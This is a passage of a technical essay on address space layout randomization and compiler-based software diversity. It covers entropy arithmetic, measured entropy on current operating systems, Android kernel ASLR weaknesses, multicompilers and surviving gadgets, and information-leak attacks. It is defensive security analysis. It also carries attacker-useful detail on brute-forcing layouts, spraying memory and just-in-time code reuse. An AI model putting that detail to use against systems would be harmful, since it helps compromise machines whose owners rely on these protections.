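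(1 + 2 + … + 2^*n*)/2^*n* = (2^*n* + 1)/2 ≈ 2^(*n*−1)

If the system draws a new layout after every try, an attacker gains nothing by ruling out values that have failed. Each try succeeds with probability 2^−*n*, regardless of earlier tries, and the expected number of tries is 2^*n*.

With 16 bits of entropy, an attacker needs on average about 32,768 tries to guess a fixed layout and 65,536 if the layout changes after every try. Changing it more than once between tries doesn't make guessing any harder. Re-randomizing therefore at most doubles the work of guessing, the same gain as adding one bit of entropy.

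PaX's documentation, which its website dates to March 2003, gives formulas for an attacker's chance of guessing a randomized memory layout. After *x* tries at guessing *n* random bits, the chance of success is *x*/2^*n* if the layout stays fixed and 1 − (1 − 2^−*n*)^*x* if it changes with each try. With 16 bits and 65,536 tries, the attacker is certain to succeed against a fixed layout and has a 63 percent chance against a changing one. Over the first few hundred tries, the two chances are almost identical, so re-randomizing barely hinders an attacker who gets only a few attempts. It is more useful when part of the layout leaks, because the leaked information goes out of date.

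### Were the test conditions fair?

Brad Spengler of grsecurity, a security project that includes PaX, accused the researchers of attacking a straw man in a message to the Dailydave mailing list, which Eren (2004) quoted in *On the Effectiveness of Address Space Randomization*. Spengler argued that the test had favored the attacker. It apparently ran over a local network, where connections are about a hundred times faster than over the Internet. Apache accepted 150 connections at once, which other services do not. The convenient pointer on Apache's stack had also saved the attacker from guessing another 24 bits.

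The speed of the network doesn't change the conclusion much. If every guess took a hundred times longer, the average attack would take six hours, which is still practical if nobody is watching. The pointer matters far more, because an attack that had to guess both offsets at once would have to guess 40 bits, which would take more than a century on average at 150 guesses a second. But Shacham's group calculated that an attacker who could find the offsets one after the other would face only about 25 bits of guessing, or roughly 31 hours. The experiment shows that 16 bits are too few, but how many bits an attack must guess depends on the flaw and the program.

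Eren complained instead that exploit writers had been using the paper's timing trick for four years, which if anything makes the threat more realistic.

Spengler and the researchers also disagreed about whether detecting crashes would help stop an attack. An average attack on Apache causes more than 30,000 crashes, and PaX's documentation advised defenders to pair ASLR with a monitor that detects and reacts to them. Shacham's group doubted that a monitor could react effectively. If it shuts the server down, anyone who can crash the server can take it offline. They cited an estimate that downtime cost Amazon about $180,000 an hour. If the monitor reacts only to ten crashes in a minute, the attacker can make nine guesses a minute and succeed in two and a half days on average. Blocking the attacker's network address does not help if the guesses come from thousands of hijacked computers.

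Spengler replied that fewer than five crashes over a long period would be enough to recognize an attack. He thought stolen credit card numbers would cost Amazon more than an hour offline would. A crash can also leave a copy of the program's memory that an administrator can use to identify the flaw and have it fixed.

The arithmetic supports Spengler, since an attacker who gets five tries at guessing 16 bits succeeds in about one of every 13,000 attacks. But this only helps defenders who have such a monitor, and PaX did not include one. In a later discussion on LWN, a Linux news site, the PaX team said that most other implementations of ASLR leave the monitor out.

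### One guess at each of a million hosts

Guessing is less rewarding for an attacker who targets many machines and gets only one try at each. Across a million hosts, raising the number of bits to guess from 16 to 28 cuts the expected successes from about 15 to about 0.004, so the attacker would have to try every host about 268 times to expect one success.

The table compares this with repeated guessing against one host at 300 tries a second. In *The Illusion of Randomness*, Binosi, Barzasi and colleagues (2024) consider that rate realistic for both local and remote attacks.

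| Bits to guess | Hosts compromised, one try at each of a million | Average time for one host, fixed layout | Average time for one host, new layout each try |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 3,906 | under half a second | under a second |
| 16 | 15 | 1.8 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| 19 | 1.9 | 15 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 28 | 0.004 | 5 days | 10 days |

Sixteen bits of randomness reduce an exploit's chance of working on a given attempt to 1 in 65,536, but they delay a persistent attacker by only a few minutes. Shacham and colleagues concluded that the only benefit of ASLR on 32-bit systems was to slow worms down slightly. That conclusion is about right for a service that restarts automatically and has no crash monitor, but it is too harsh for a program that stays down after a crash, because the attacker gets only one try.

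### How much entropy current systems provide

Shacham's group expected 64-bit machines to solve the problem, since at least 40 address bits would probably be available for randomization. But programs on 64-bit x86 machines normally use 47 address bits, and 12 of those specify the position within a page, so at most 35 can be random. Apple's M1 processor uses larger pages, which reduces the maximum to 33.

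Binosi and colleagues measured how much of this maximum desktop systems use. Their test program recorded about 60 addresses on each run, and they collected millions of samples from Ubuntu Linux 22.04, Windows 11 and macOS 13.4. Because macOS picks some offsets only when the machine starts, they rebooted their Mac 5,500 times.

| System | Entropy of program code, in bits | Entropy of libraries, in bits | Hits from one guess at the libraries of a million machines |
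| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linux 5.17 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 0.002 |
| Linux 6.4, libraries over 2 MB | 28.8 | 19.0 | 1.9 |
| Windows 11 | 17.0 | 19.0 | 2 |
| macOS on an M1 | 11.6 | 15.6 | 20 |

The last column is a lower bound because it assumes that every position is equally likely, whereas an attacker with only one guess will choose the most common position. The assumption is reasonable for libraries, which Binosi's group found to be spread evenly, but it fails for other kinds of memory. On Windows, for example, heap addresses near the middle of their range occur more often than those at the ends.

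Windows randomizes the positions of libraries and program code only at boot, and macOS does the same for libraries, which weakens the protection further. Every program on the machine then has a given library at the same address. An attacker who can already run an ordinary program on the machine can look up the address there instead of guessing it. For a remote attacker, the layout stays the same after every crash until the next reboot, even if the service, unlike Apache, does not use child processes.

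Linux re-randomizes all of a program's addresses each time the program starts, and it performed best in the comparison, apart from the drop to 19 random bits for large libraries. In *ASLRn't*, Justin Miller (who publishes as zolutal) traced that drop to a performance improvement in Linux 5.18. On several common file systems, the kernel began to align any file of at least 2 megabytes to a 2-megabyte boundary so it could use larger memory pages. This fixes the lowest 21 bits of the address instead of the lowest 12, a loss of nine random bits. The change affected libc on many systems, where it had recently grown past 2 megabytes.

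The result was worse for 32-bit programs. Linux gave them only eight random bits by default, and the alignment removed all eight, so libc loaded at the same address every time. The problem had been public on Ubuntu's bug tracker for more than a year before Miller wrote about it. The alignment did not make libc faster either, at least in its usual build. Weimer (2024), in *ASLRn't is still alive and well on x86 kernels, despite CVE-2024-26621 patch*, pointed out that the system loads libc in pieces smaller than 2 megabytes, so none can use the larger pages. Tests that Will Dormann posted to an Openwall mailing list (2024) showed that a patch had restored randomization for 32-bit programs on 64-bit kernels, but that 32-bit kernels still loaded libc at a constant address.

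To test whether 19 bits can stop an attacker, Binosi's group installed a version of sudo, the Unix program for running commands as administrator, that was old enough to contain a known overflow. They ran their exploit 500 times on Linux 6.4. Each run took an average of 555,765 tries and about 33 minutes. The number of tries was close to the 2^19 = 524,288 that the formula predicts for a layout that changes every time. With eight copies running in parallel, the first one succeeded after about four minutes. At the speed of a single copy, guessing 28.8 bits would have taken about 19 days.

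### Attacks that need fewer bits

Even the measured entropy can overstate the protection, because some attacks don't need an exact address. If attackers can fill a large area of memory with copies of their data, a guess succeeds if it lands on any copy. PaX's documentation accounted for this by subtracting the bits of randomness that the copies cancel. By its estimate, canceling all the randomization of a region would take 256 megabytes of data, more than attackers could usually supply.

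Attackers have since found cases where much less is enough. A 2023 exploit for a flaw in the Linux program loader filled up to 6 megabytes of memory with copies of one string. Binosi and colleagues put the entropy of that memory area at about 24.5 bits, but the copies raised the chance of success to 1 in 4,096 per try. At 300 tries a second, such an attack takes about 14 seconds.

An attacker can also use the address of one memory region to narrow down the address of another. Linux places the heap a limited random distance after the program's code. Guessing the code's address from scratch takes about 18 days at 300 tries a second, but an attacker who knows a heap address needs only about 27 seconds.

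Binosi's group recommend at least 24 bits of entropy for code and libraries, and preferably 30 or more. By their own assumptions, 24 bits seems too low, since it would resist guessing for only about 16 hours, compared with about 41 days for 30 bits.

### How entropy disappears unnoticed

Linux had lost entropy before the alignment problem, also without most users noticing. Marco Gisbert (2016) lists several cases in *Exploiting Linux And PaX ASLRS Weaknesses On 32 And 64 Bit Systems*. An arithmetic error had cut the randomness of the stack by a factor of four, and a weakness on AMD's Bulldozer processors had removed three bits of entropy, or 87.5 percent of the possible positions.

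Krause (2024), in *Toolchain Necromancy*, found that improvements to a system can reduce the entropy of old programs' memory addresses. For years, a widely used Linux linker marked its output as needing 2-megabyte alignment. Linux ignored the mark until kernel version 5.10 and version 2.35 of the standard library began to apply it, which made the addresses of unchanged programs easier to predict. Krause found affected files in the Linux packages of Slack and VMware Workstation.

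Other systems were built without address randomization. OSv is a small operating system for cloud servers that runs a single application together with the kernel. Wollman and Hastings (2026), in *Hardening the OSv Unikernel with Efficient Address Randomization*, found that OSv instances had almost identical memory layouts, and modified OSv to randomize the positions of the application and its thread stacks.

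### A fixed address in the Android kernel

Operating systems also randomize the kernel's position in memory, usually once per boot. Google's Project Zero, which looks for unknown vulnerabilities, reported in November 2025 that attackers could bypass this kernel ASLR on many Android phones.

The weakness is the *linear map*, a range of kernel addresses that corresponds one to one with physical memory. A piece of kernel data has its ordinary, randomized address and a second address in the linear map. On arm64, the processor architecture that most phones use, Linux now always starts the linear map at the same address, so anyone who knows where the data is in physical memory can calculate its address in the map.

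Many phones still randomize the kernel's physical location, but Google's Pixel phones load the kernel at the same physical address on every boot. For a given kernel build, the linear-map address of any built-in kernel data is therefore the same on every Pixel of the same kind. An attack that can use this address doesn't have to guess any of its bits, so kernel ASLR doesn't reduce the number of phones the attack can reach.

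The attacker still needs a vulnerability that lets them write to kernel memory. They also cannot run code through the linear map, so it does not help them find gadgets. Project Zero considers this a minor limitation, because kernel attackers often only need to read and change data.

Even phones that randomize the kernel's physical location are not completely safe. Seth Jenkins of Project Zero ran a program that claimed about 5 gigabytes of memory on a Samsung S23, then restarted the phone, and repeated this 100 times. The program got some of the same physical pages every time. An attacker could use such pages to place data at an address known in advance.

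Linux developers had deliberately given up randomizing the linear map's address. Android's kernel supports adding memory while the system runs, so it has to reserve space in the linear map for memory that might appear later. Its addresses are only 39 bits long, which leaves no space for moving the map. Biesheuvel (2025), in *arm64/mm*, proposed deleting the randomization because it never took effect on Android and would soon work only on obsolete systems. The loss was also limited to at most eight bits of randomness, because in Biesheuvel's original design the kernel chose among 1-gigabyte steps in a 256-gigabyte region.

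Project Zero reported the fixed linear map to the Linux kernel team and the fixed physical address to the Pixel team, and both called the behavior intended. The kernel developers later reconsidered. In *arm64*, Biesheuvel (2026) acknowledged that a "substantial fraction" of Android phones may load the kernel at a predictable place, and proposed a patch series to remove the writable linear-map address of kernel data. Will Deacon (2026), who maintains the arm64 code, picked up patches from the series in June. The patches do not address Jenkins's Samsung experiment, which involved ordinary program memory. Phone owners may also have to wait for them, since Shehada and Qian found that Linux fixes reach Pixels slowly.

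Project Zero considers kernel ASLR useful despite the weaknesses it found. The team says that it makes exploits more complicated and less reliable, and that it plays an important role against attacks over a network. But the team also says that nobody should rely on it to stop an attacker who can already run programs on the device, since such attackers have many ways to find the kernel's address. Researchers have known for years how to find the address through side effects of the processor hardware, but neither Project Zero nor Google's Threat Intelligence Group has seen a real attack on Android do this. In a message that Biesheuvel quoted in January 2026, Jenkins wrote that real attackers overwhelmingly prefer other approaches, including the fixed linear map. If so, blocking those easier approaches is worthwhile even while harder ones still work.

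### What a defender can check

A defender can find many of these problems by looking at the addresses a program actually receives. Miller started a program 1,000 times, recorded where libc loaded and counted the bits that changed. Doucha (2024), in *Add test for ASLRn't bug*, added a similar check to the Linux Test Project, a collection of kernel tests. By default it fails if library addresses have fewer than eight random bits, and a strict mode compares the number of random bits with the kernel's settings. Eight bits is very little randomness, so the strict mode is the better choice. On Windows and macOS, the defender has to repeat the measurement across reboots.

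Counting the address bits that change gives only an upper limit on entropy. If 19 bits change, the entropy cannot exceed 19 bits, but it may be lower if some positions are more common than others or if one region's position depends on another's.

Address randomization also depends on how a program was built. On Linux, an executable built without position-independent code stays at a fixed address regardless of system settings. Krause published a script that finds files with excessive alignment, which recompiling with a current linker usually fixes. Only the vendor can recompile commercial software.

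On Linux, administrators can also raise the number of random bits. In a Launchpad discussion of the alignment bug, Ubuntu's developers considered raising the default for 32-bit programs from 8 bits to 16, the maximum on x86. They warned that this might break a few programs that need a lot of memory. Switching to a 64-bit version of the program, if available, is a better solution.

Finally, defenders should find out whether an exposed service restarts with the same layout after a crash, and how many crashes it takes before someone investigates. With 19 random bits and a fixed layout, an attacker who can make 300 tries a second needs about 15 minutes on average to guess the addresses. If the service stays down after the fifth crash, the same attacker has about one chance in 105,000 of succeeding.

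## Compiling a different program for each user

Address randomization moves each library as a whole, so an attacker who learns one address can calculate the others in that library. To prevent this, a defender also has to vary the program's internals, so that distances measured on the attacker's copy are wrong on other users' copies. In their 2014 survey, Larsen and colleagues classify methods of doing this by what they vary and when in a program's life they do so.

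### What to vary

A compiler makes many arbitrary choices when it turns source code into machine instructions. Two instructions may do the same job, two calculations may work in either order, and a function can sit anywhere in the file. An ordinary compiler picks the option estimated to run fastest, and picks the same one every time. A diversifying compiler also checks that a change is safe, but then uses a random number to decide whether to make it.

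| Level | What can differ between variants | Attacks it interferes with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | Choice between equivalent instructions, their order, the registers they use, extra instructions that do nothing | Code reuse with gadgets |
| Blocks | Order of the short stretches of code that make up a function | Code reuse with gadgets |
| Functions | Order of the functions in the file | Code reuse with gadgets or whole functions |
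| Stack and data | Padding and order of variables, order of fields in a record, spacing of items on the heap | Memory corruption |
| Encoding | The byte patterns that stand for instructions | Code injection |

Changing individual instructions can destroy a gadget, whereas reordering functions only moves it. But some attacks call a complete library function and need only its starting address. Replacing instructions with others of the same length doesn't change any starting address, so these attacks still work. Most systems in the survey therefore combine at least two kinds of change.

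Neither helps if the attacker only wants to alter data, such as the field that records which user a program is running as. The defender then has to vary the layout of the data. The compiler can reorder the fields of a record because the source code refers to them by name, but it can't do this where other programs or hardware rely on a fixed order.

The number of variants also depends on the program. Larsen and colleagues warn that swapping equivalent instructions may produce many variants in theory but few in practice if only a handful of functions contain instructions with equivalents.

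### Scrambling the instruction set

Instruction-set randomization gives each program its own encoding. In the simplest version, the system combines the program's bytes with a secret key using exclusive-or, an operation that flips a bit wherever the key has a 1. The system restores each instruction just before it runs by applying the same key again. Code that an attacker injects was never encoded, so decoding turns it into nonsense and the program usually crashes.

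It was slow because ordinary processors have no such decoding step, so another program has to handle the scrambled instructions in software. The survey lists overheads for a prototype that Kc and colleagues built in 2003: 33 percent for a file-transfer program, 1,974 percent for sendmail and 28,781 percent for a Fibonacci calculation, which therefore took almost 289 times as long. File transfer probably slowed down least because it spends much of its time waiting for the disk and network.

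Later systems had lower overhead. Barrantes and colleagues measured 62 percent on the Apache web server in 2005, and Williams and colleagues reduced it to 17 percent in 2009 with a system that stores and reuses translated code.

By then the method had lost most of its purpose, since non-executable memory also stops code injection and adds almost no overhead. Simple scrambling does not stop code reuse, because these attacks run the victim's own code, which already has the right encoding. Some later schemes also randomize the addresses of instructions, which interferes with gadgets, but they still need the extra software layer.

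### When to vary it

The survey's overhead figures show how much the timing matters. They come from different benchmarks, so small differences between rows mean little.

| When | What varies | Slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compilation | Do-nothing instructions, mostly in rarely used code | 1% |
| Linking | Order of functions and data | 0% to 4% |
| Installation, finished at loading | Order of code blocks | 5% |
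| Installation, finished during execution | Address of every instruction | 13% to 16% |
| Loading | Order of code fragments | 1% to 5% |
| Execution | Placement of items on the heap | 5% (Firefox) to 20% |
| Execution | Code that the program generates as it runs | 15% (Java) to 250% (JavaScript) |

The compiler has the source code and can already determine which changes are safe. It can also measure which parts of the program run most often and leave those mostly unchanged. Larsen, Brunthaler and Franz (2014) report that this reduces the slowdown from 5 percent to about 1 percent, while leaving attackers between 1 and 30 percent more gadgets than uniform diversification would. Since uniform diversification removes up to 99.95 percent of the original gadgets, the smaller slowdown is worth the extra gadgets. The disadvantage is that the vendor has to produce and deliver a separate file for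 each user.

Linking joins the separately compiled parts of a program, so it is the first step where a tool can reorder all of the program's functions. Diversifying at link time also works with compilers that the defender cannot modify.

A defender who has only the finished program can diversify it no earlier than installation. Every user downloads the same file, and a tool on each user's computer rewrites it differently. The tool must first distinguish instructions from data, which no method can do correctly for every program. A mistake may break the program, but conservative rewriting leaves some code unchanged for attackers to use. Rewriting the file also invalidates the vendor's digital signature.

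Randomizing at load time leaves the file on disk unchanged, so its signature remains valid, and the program gets a new layout every time it starts. However, programs cannot share one copy of a library in memory if each shuffles it differently.

Some programs generate machine code as they run, and no earlier stage can vary that code. Browsers, for example, translate JavaScript into machine code while the user is looking at the page.

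The survey found slowdowns of about 1 to 11 percent for methods that vary a program before distribution and 1 to 250 percent for those that vary it afterward. The best methods of both types are fast enough, but Larsen and colleagues caution that the two fastest rewriting tools may sometimes change what the program does.

### An app store that compiles on demand

In *E unibus pluram* (2010), Franz proposed putting the diversifying compiler, or "multicompiler", inside an app store. Developers would submit a program as before, and the store would compile a new variant for each download, using a fresh random seed.

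Franz argued that four changes had made this practical. Software now reached users over the Internet, so nobody had to press identical discs. Compilers had become so reliable that people routinely ran their output without testing it. Cloud companies rented out computing power by the hour. And computers had become fast enough that users would accept a small slowdown, which he expected to be at most about 5 percent.

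He based his cost estimate on Firefox, which took about 30 minutes to compile on a dedicated server. A comparable Amazon server cost $131.60 per 730-hour month, or about 9 cents per build. That is little for a paid program, but the total would be large for a free one with hundreds of millions of users.

### Homescu's multicompiler

Homescu, Jackson and colleagues (2015), in *Large-scale Automated Software Diversity*, built such a system by modifying LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler. It makes two kinds of change:

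1. Before each instruction, with a probability the defender chooses, it inserts an instruction that does nothing (a NOP). It picks at random from five, one of which is one byte long and the others two.
2. It puts neighboring instructions in a random order, as long as no instruction runs before another whose result it needs.

Inserted instructions push all later code to new addresses. They can also destroy unintended gadgets, which arise because x86 instructions vary in length and the processor can start reading at any byte. In one of the paper's examples, a program contains two harmless two-byte instructions. If the processor starts at the second byte, it reads a different instruction followed by a return, which makes a usable gadget. Inserting a do-nothing instruction between the original two destroys the gadget, and so does swapping them.

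Homescu and colleagues tested the slowdown on a standard set of processor benchmarks, building 25 variants of each program for each setting:

| Setting | Slowdown | Growth in file size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NOP before half of the instructions | 1% to 23%, average 5% | 4% to 23% |
| NOP before every instruction | 1% to 40% | 10% to just over 40% |
| Random instruction order | up to 9% | negligible |

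The 23 and 40 percent figures come from the same speech-recognition program, which slowed down almost twice as much as the next-worst program. The average matches Franz's prediction, but a vendor whose program slowed down as much as the speech recognizer would probably not accept it.

At Amazon's spot prices for April 2013, compiling a million different builds of Firefox would have cost between $7,020 and $13,520, depending on the type of server. That is about a cent per build, compared with Franz's figure of 9 cents. Part of the saving came from reading and partly optimizing the source code only once. The system saved the result in LLVM's intermediate form and started each variant from there, which cut compilation time by 60 percent. Storing a million finished variants, about 38 terabytes, would have cost $103 a day.

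Meeting peak demand would have been harder. Users downloaded Firefox 4 more than 7 million times in its first 24 hours. A build took 0.39 hours on the cheapest type of server, so giving each user a separate variant would have cost about $49,000 but kept roughly 114,000 servers busy all day. Larsen, Brunthaler and Franz suggest stockpiling variants in advance and handing out some more than once if the stockpile runs low. This is a sensible compromise because, if a million variants were spread evenly across 7 million users, an exploit for one variant would still reach only one user in a million.

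### Counting the gadgets that survive

Homescu and colleagues measured protection by counting *surviving gadgets*, those that do the same thing at the same place in two versions of a program. A code-reuse attack can work unchanged on both versions only if all the gadgets it uses survive.

Their tool looks for instruction sequences that start at the same distance from the beginning of the code in both files and end in a return or another suitable jump. It removes any do-nothing instructions, sorts the rest to cancel the effect of reordering, and compares the two sequences. The tool ignores ASLR, and it tends to count too many survivors because sorting can make different sequences look alike.

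Random ordering alone removed more than 95 percent of the original program's gadgets on average. Inserting a NOP before every instruction left less than 4 percent of them overall, and less than 1 percent in all but two of the test programs. Inserting NOPs only half the time worked almost as well and slowed the programs much less. Combining the methods moved or removed up to 99.99 percent of the gadgets.

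These figures apply to an attacker who has studied only the undiversified program. An adaptive attacker would collect several variants and look for gadgets that many of them share. The researchers therefore built 30 variants of each test program at each setting and compared them in pairs.

The results depended on how often the compiler inserted NOPs. At a probability of 1 percent, the variants shared many gadgets, especially near the beginning of the program, because the compiler had inserted few NOPs by that point. At 100 percent, the variants again had too much in common, because they all had a NOP before each ordinary instruction and differed only in which of the five NOPs the compiler had picked. Comparing variants with the original program misses this problem, since they can differ greatly from the original and still resemble one another.

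Some gadgets survived in many variants whatever the setting, clustered at the beginning and end of the program. They belonged to the standard code that starts a C program and cleans up after it, which the linker copies from ready-made files that the multicompiler never processed. An attacker would look there first, because an exploit that used only those gadgets would have the same chance of working on every variant. A defender can't tell from the number of surviving gadgets whether they are enough for a working attack, but the simple remedy is to diversify those files too.

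Larsen, Brunthaler and Franz also tried attacks that two published tools had generated for the original program, and none worked on the diversified versions. Like Forrest's test of stack padding, this test did not include an adaptive attacker.

### High entropy without protection

Inserting do-nothing instructions (NOPs) can create any amount of entropy without reducing an exploit's reach. Suppose a compiler places between 0 and 1,023 one-byte NOPs directly in front of one gadget, choosing the number at random. This produces 1,024 equally likely variants, or ten bits of entropy. The exploit's reach is still 1, because an attacker who sends the processor to the gadget's old address will succeed on every variant. The processor runs through any NOPs there without effect and arrives at the gadget.

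Homescu and colleagues use an example like this to argue that entropy is not enough to measure diversity. Their survivor test handles the example correctly because it removes do-nothing instructions before comparing.

Even when an attacker has to guess, the entropy of a whole program is a poor measure of how hard a single gadget is to locate. If 1,000 instructions come before a gadget and the compiler inserts a NOP before half of them, the gadget moves by about 900 bytes on average, and the shifts cluster around that value. By the paper's formula, ignoring padding between functions, the most common shift occurs in about one variant in 75. With a million instructions before the gadget, the most common shift still occurs in one variant in 2,400. An attacker who needs only one gadget therefore has far fewer effective bits to guess than the 28 or so that ASLR provides for libraries on Linux.

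The paper's prediction that the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of gadgets depends on each gadget moving independently. This is roughly true of gadgets that are far apart, but those close together share nearly all the insertions that came before them. Once an attacker has located one gadget, a second one ten instructions later can be in only 21 places, since ten insertions add at most 20 bytes.

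### What stops working when every copy differs

Much of the software industry's routine work, such as processing crash reports, relies on all users having the same file. A crash report contains the address where the program stopped, and the developer's server uses one table to translate addresses into lines of source code. It then counts how many users hit the same bug. If every user has a different variant, the same bug appears at a different address in every report. The server could recover the standard address by regenerating the user's variant from its seed, but then it needs access to the seeds, and anyone who steals them can rebuild the variants.

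Larsen, Brunthaler and Franz propose splitting each seed, storing half with the program and half in the cloud, so that a thief needs both. This helps, but the vendor still has to combine the halves whenever it uses the seed.

Patches raise a similar problem, because vendors save bandwidth by sending only the differences between the old and new versions, which assumes that everybody has the same old version. In Franz's design, the user's computer sends its seed to the store, which compiles both the old and new source code with that seed and sends the difference between the results. Franz expected this to hide repairs from attackers too, since they couldn't interpret a patch without the matching program.

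That works against an attacker who intercepts somebody else's patch. But an attacker can also install the program, request an update and compare their copy before and after. If the seed is unchanged, only the repair differs. To hide it, the store has to use a new seed and send the whole program again, which is expensive for users on mobile data.

Digital signatures are less of an obstacle, because a store that compiles variants can sign each one before delivery. But users can no longer check a download against a single published fingerprint, because the correct file differs from user to user.

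This loss matters more for open-source software, where developers increasingly want *reproducible builds*, which let anyone compile the published source code and confirm that the result matches the vendor's file exactly. This makes it hard to hide a backdoor in that file. With random variants, the person checking needs the seed. The Linux kernel documentation's *Reproducible builds* tells developers who randomize data layouts to generate the seed in advance so that every build uses the same value. If they publish that seed, attackers can use it too. A vendor could give each user only their own seed, but then nobody else could check that user's copy.

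Compiling a different program for each user makes two kinds of caching less effective. Networks that deliver popular downloads keep a copy near users and serve it many times, but this saves nothing if each file has only one recipient. Developers save time by recompiling only the parts of a program that have changed. Inserting NOPs late in compilation preserves much of that saving, as the Firefox figures show, but changing the layout of data does not, because all the code that uses a record must use the same field positions. Cook (2025) changed the Linux build system so that a new seed forces a complete rebuild, since partial rebuilds could combine incompatible layouts.

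Finally, vendors normally test the exact file they ship. Larsen, Brunthaler and Franz suggest testing a sample of variants instead, and argue that simple changes such as inserted NOPs rarely introduce errors. They are probably right about NOPs, but when every machine runs an untested variant, even a rare compiler error will affect someone, and the developer may struggle to reproduce it.

### What people use in 2025 and 2026

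Larsen, Brunthaler and Franz predicted in 2014 that diversified software would reach the commercial market within three years. More than a decade later, software stores that compile a new variant for every download remain rare, and operating systems account for most of the diversification in use.

The Linux kernel's randstruct feature, which is off by default, randomizes the order of fields in sensitive data records when the kernel is compiled. It applies to records made up entirely of function addresses and to others that developers have marked. According to *Kernel hardening options*, the feature slows the kernel somewhat, uses some extra memory, and prevents investigators from using forensic tools such as Volatility.

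When Cook adapted Randstruct from the PaX and grsecurity code, he explained in *Makefile.gcc plugins* that it suits organizations that compile their own kernel and keep the seed private. Most people get a ready-made kernel from a distribution such as Ubuntu or Fedora. Other companies supply drivers for these kernels, and their drivers must use the same data layout, so the distribution has to reveal the seed. Niebuhr (2023) pointed out in *Post Compile-Time RandStruct* that millions of users therefore have the same seed or no randomization. An attacker who writes an exploit for one of these kernels does not have to guess the layout on other machines running the same kernel. AI agents like Shehada and Qian's have probably also made it easy to adapt the exploit to another distribution's kernel.

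Niebuhr (2026), in *[RFC v3 0/5] Bootpatch-SLR*, proposes a set of patches that shuffle the fields when the machine starts. A modified compiler records every place in the code that refers to a field, and at startup the kernel picks a random order and corrects those places. Every user can install the same signed file and still get a different layout. A missed reference would make the kernel read the wrong field, so a companion tool compares the fields that each instruction uses with randomization on and off, though it checks only code that runs during the test. As of July 2026, the system worked only on x86-64 processors, needed a custom compiler and covered most of one record, the one that describes a running task.

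Maintaining even the existing randstruct feature takes work. Bauermann (2025), in *[PATCH 3/3] Revert "hardening"*, reported that randstruct broke test builds for two processor families with version 15 of the GCC compiler. It also conflicts with Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors and that kernel developers have begun to use. Brown (2026) proposed leaving randstruct off by default in test builds wherever Rust is available.

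*[PATCH v2] rust* allows the combination with the Clang compiler, but notes that Clang does not guarantee the same layout across versions and that GCC uses a different random number generator. A vendor regenerating a user's variant for a crash report or patch would therefore have to keep the exact compiler as well as the seed.

OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, comes closest to giving every machine its own program. Since 2017 it has relinked its kernel after every boot, joining the same compiled pieces in a new random order for the next start. isopenbsdsecu.re's *KARL (Kernel Address Randomized Link)* describes the method's limits. An attacker who can read kernel memory can still discover the layout, although ordinary users cannot read the new kernel file. The method also conflicts with trusted boot, which starts only kernels with an approved signature, because each machine would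 have to sign its own kernel after each relinking. Relinking is coarser than Homescu's method because it keeps the distances inside each compiled piece the same, but it avoids recompilation and the vendor still distributes one set of files.

OpenBSD does the same for its C library, and *OpenBSD 7.3 released* (cypherpunks2, 2023) notes that it had extended this to its remote-login server. isopenbsdsecu.re's *Libc symbols randomization* says the library version defeats attacks that depend on leaking a single address. It also quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake, who dismissed the idea in 2016, saying that only academics still cared about code-reuse attacks built from gadgets. His judgment now looks wrong, since Shehada and Qian's agent was still building chains of gadgets for Android exploits in 2026.

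Linux cannot simply copy OpenBSD because, as one reader explains in *Comments on "OpenBSD kernel address randomized link"*, the Linux kernel starts its drivers in an order that depends on how the linker ordered them. Accardi (2020), in *Function Granular KASLR*, proposed reordering individual kernel functions when the kernel loads instead. In Phoronix's *Benchmarking The Performance Overhead To Linux's Proposed FGKASLR Security Feature*, ordinary kernel ASLR reduced performance by about 1 percent over 27 tests, and the new method reduced it by about 4 percent more.

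In October 2023, the kernel developer H. Peter Anvin argued that the effort should go into this approach because it avoids the "one leak and it's over" problem. Ingo Molnar, another maintainer, agreed. But the patches had not entered the main kernel by January 2024, according to a tool description on ecosyste.ms.

Compilers that produce complete variants remain mostly research tools. *Protecting Cryptographic Libraries against Side-Channel and Code-Reuse Attacks* (2024) tested the open-source Multicompiler, which can shuffle functions and stack variables and insert NOPs. The tool still depended on LLVM 3.8, a version from 2016. In a newer approach, compiler-assisted code randomization, the compiler adds a small amount of information to the program so that a later tool can shuffle its functions and blocks without guessing what is code. *Fool Me If You Can* (2026) used this approach to test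 AI models that recognize similar programs. The paper also notes that malware authors diversify their code to evade detection.

With both OpenBSD's relinking and Niebuhr's patches, the vendor tests, signs and distributes one set of files, and the randomizing happens on the user's machine. Per-download compilation would require the vendor to change all of those steps and guard millions of seeds. The extra security would be limited, because ASLR already hinders attackers who know no addresses, and an attacker who can read large parts of a program's memory can find the gadgets in any variant. Compiling per user helps most against attackers who have learned an address or two but cannot read the code.

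## Keeping a variant secret and changing it over time

Diversity protects a machine only while the attacker doesn't know its key. An *information leak* is any flaw or side effect that reveals part of the key, such as an error message that contains a memory address or a bug that returns more data than the user asked for. Larsen and colleagues also count *side channels* as leaks, where the attacker works out what is happening inside a program from something visible outside it, usually its response time.

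A leak is so damaging because the attacker can build it into the exploit. Suppose a million machines each have their own 28-bit key. An exploit that contains a guess has a reach of 2^−28. An exploit that reads the key from the victim and then fills in the right addresses is also a single fixed program, and the attacker can send the same one to all million machines. If the leak works on 90 percent of them, the reach is about 0.9, however long the key is. (A developer who varies a language model's prompt has a similar problem if an attacker can get the model to repeat it.)

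### Reading the code during the attack

With ordinary ASLR, one leaked address from a library reveals where all of its code is. Shuffling the library's contents was supposed to prevent this. In *Just-In-Time Code Reuse* (2013), Snow, Monrose and colleagues tested that idea against an attacker who can read the victim's memory repeatedly and already knows one valid code address. They assumed a stronger defense than anyone had deployed, one that randomized the locations of functions, blocks and individual instructions every time the program started.

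Their tool reads the page of code around the known address. Code refers to other code, so that page contains the addresses of further pages. By following these addresses, the tool avoids touching unused memory, which would crash the program. It collects gadgets from the pages it reads and assembles an attack from them. In a browser, a script on a web page can do all of this.

| Target | How the tool read memory | Pages read per second | Time to a finished attack |
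| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet Explorer 8 | A real flaw | 3.3 | 22.5 seconds |
| Internet Explorer 10 with a test plug-in | A string-formatting flaw | 22.4 | 15.4 seconds |
| Internet Explorer 10 with a test plug-in | A function that returns any byte | 84 | 2.3 seconds |

The researchers wrote the two plug-in flaws themselves, so the first row is the most realistic. In a stored copy of Internet Explorer's memory, the tool could build an attack from 78 percent of the possible starting pages, so an attacker did not need a particular starting address.

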